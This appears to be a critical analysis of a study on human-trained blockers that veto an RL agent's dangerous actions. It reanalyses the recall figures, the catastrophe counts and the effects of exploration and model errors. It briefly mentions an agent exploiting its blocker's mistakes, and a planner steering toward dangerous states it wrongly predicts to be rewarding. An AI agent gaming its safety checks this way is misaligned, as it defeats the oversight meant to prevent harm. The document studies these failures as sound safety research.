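Prakash and colleagues say that the hybrid data gave higher recall on average, but their recall figures average 98% for the hybrid data and 98.5% for the ordinary data. The hybrid data clearly improved accuracy, so its main benefit was fewer false alarms. After 500 steps, the blocker trained on ordinary data caught nearly every dangerous action, mostly by blocking about nine in ten of all the test actions, judging from its scores.

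They attribute the better blocker to more varied data, since the hybrid agent explored more randomly than the ordinary one. Under their schedule, the human's 25 episodes fell within the 50 in which the hybrid agent still moved at random. If so, the improvement came from random exploration rather than the model's predictions. Researchers could get the same benefit for any blocker by making the agent act more randomly while a human is there to stop it.

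The main experiments used blockers trained on 1,000 steps of human oversight. In Island Navigation, the hybrid agent's blocker caught every dangerous action in its test after this training, but the agent still had 22 catastrophes. The ordinary agent's blocker caught 96%, but that agent had 157 catastrophes, compared with 188 for an agent with no blocker.

If the blocker had missed 4% of dangerous actions during training and the agent had attempted 188 of them, only about eight would have got through, but there were 157 catastrophes. The blocker may have missed a larger share because the agent's later behaviour differed from the test data (distributional shift). The agent may also have made many more attempts. At a 4% miss rate, about 3,900 attempts would account for all 157 catastrophes. The agent had to choose again when the blocker rejected an action, but Prakash and colleagues don't mention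 a penalty, so it may have had little reason to stop proposing dangerous moves. Counting the blocked actions would show how much each factor contributed.

A learned model may also be wrong about places the agent has never visited. The planner picks the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, so if the model wrongly predicts a large reward somewhere dangerous, the planner will lead the agent there. The Road Runner agent exploited its blocker's mistakes in a similar way, but a planner can act on an error before the agent has ever benefited from it.

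The 2023 Atari shield by Goodall and Belardinelli also used a learned model, but it needed expert labels for unsafe states. A model can predict that the agent will reach a state, but someone must already have recognised that state as dangerous.
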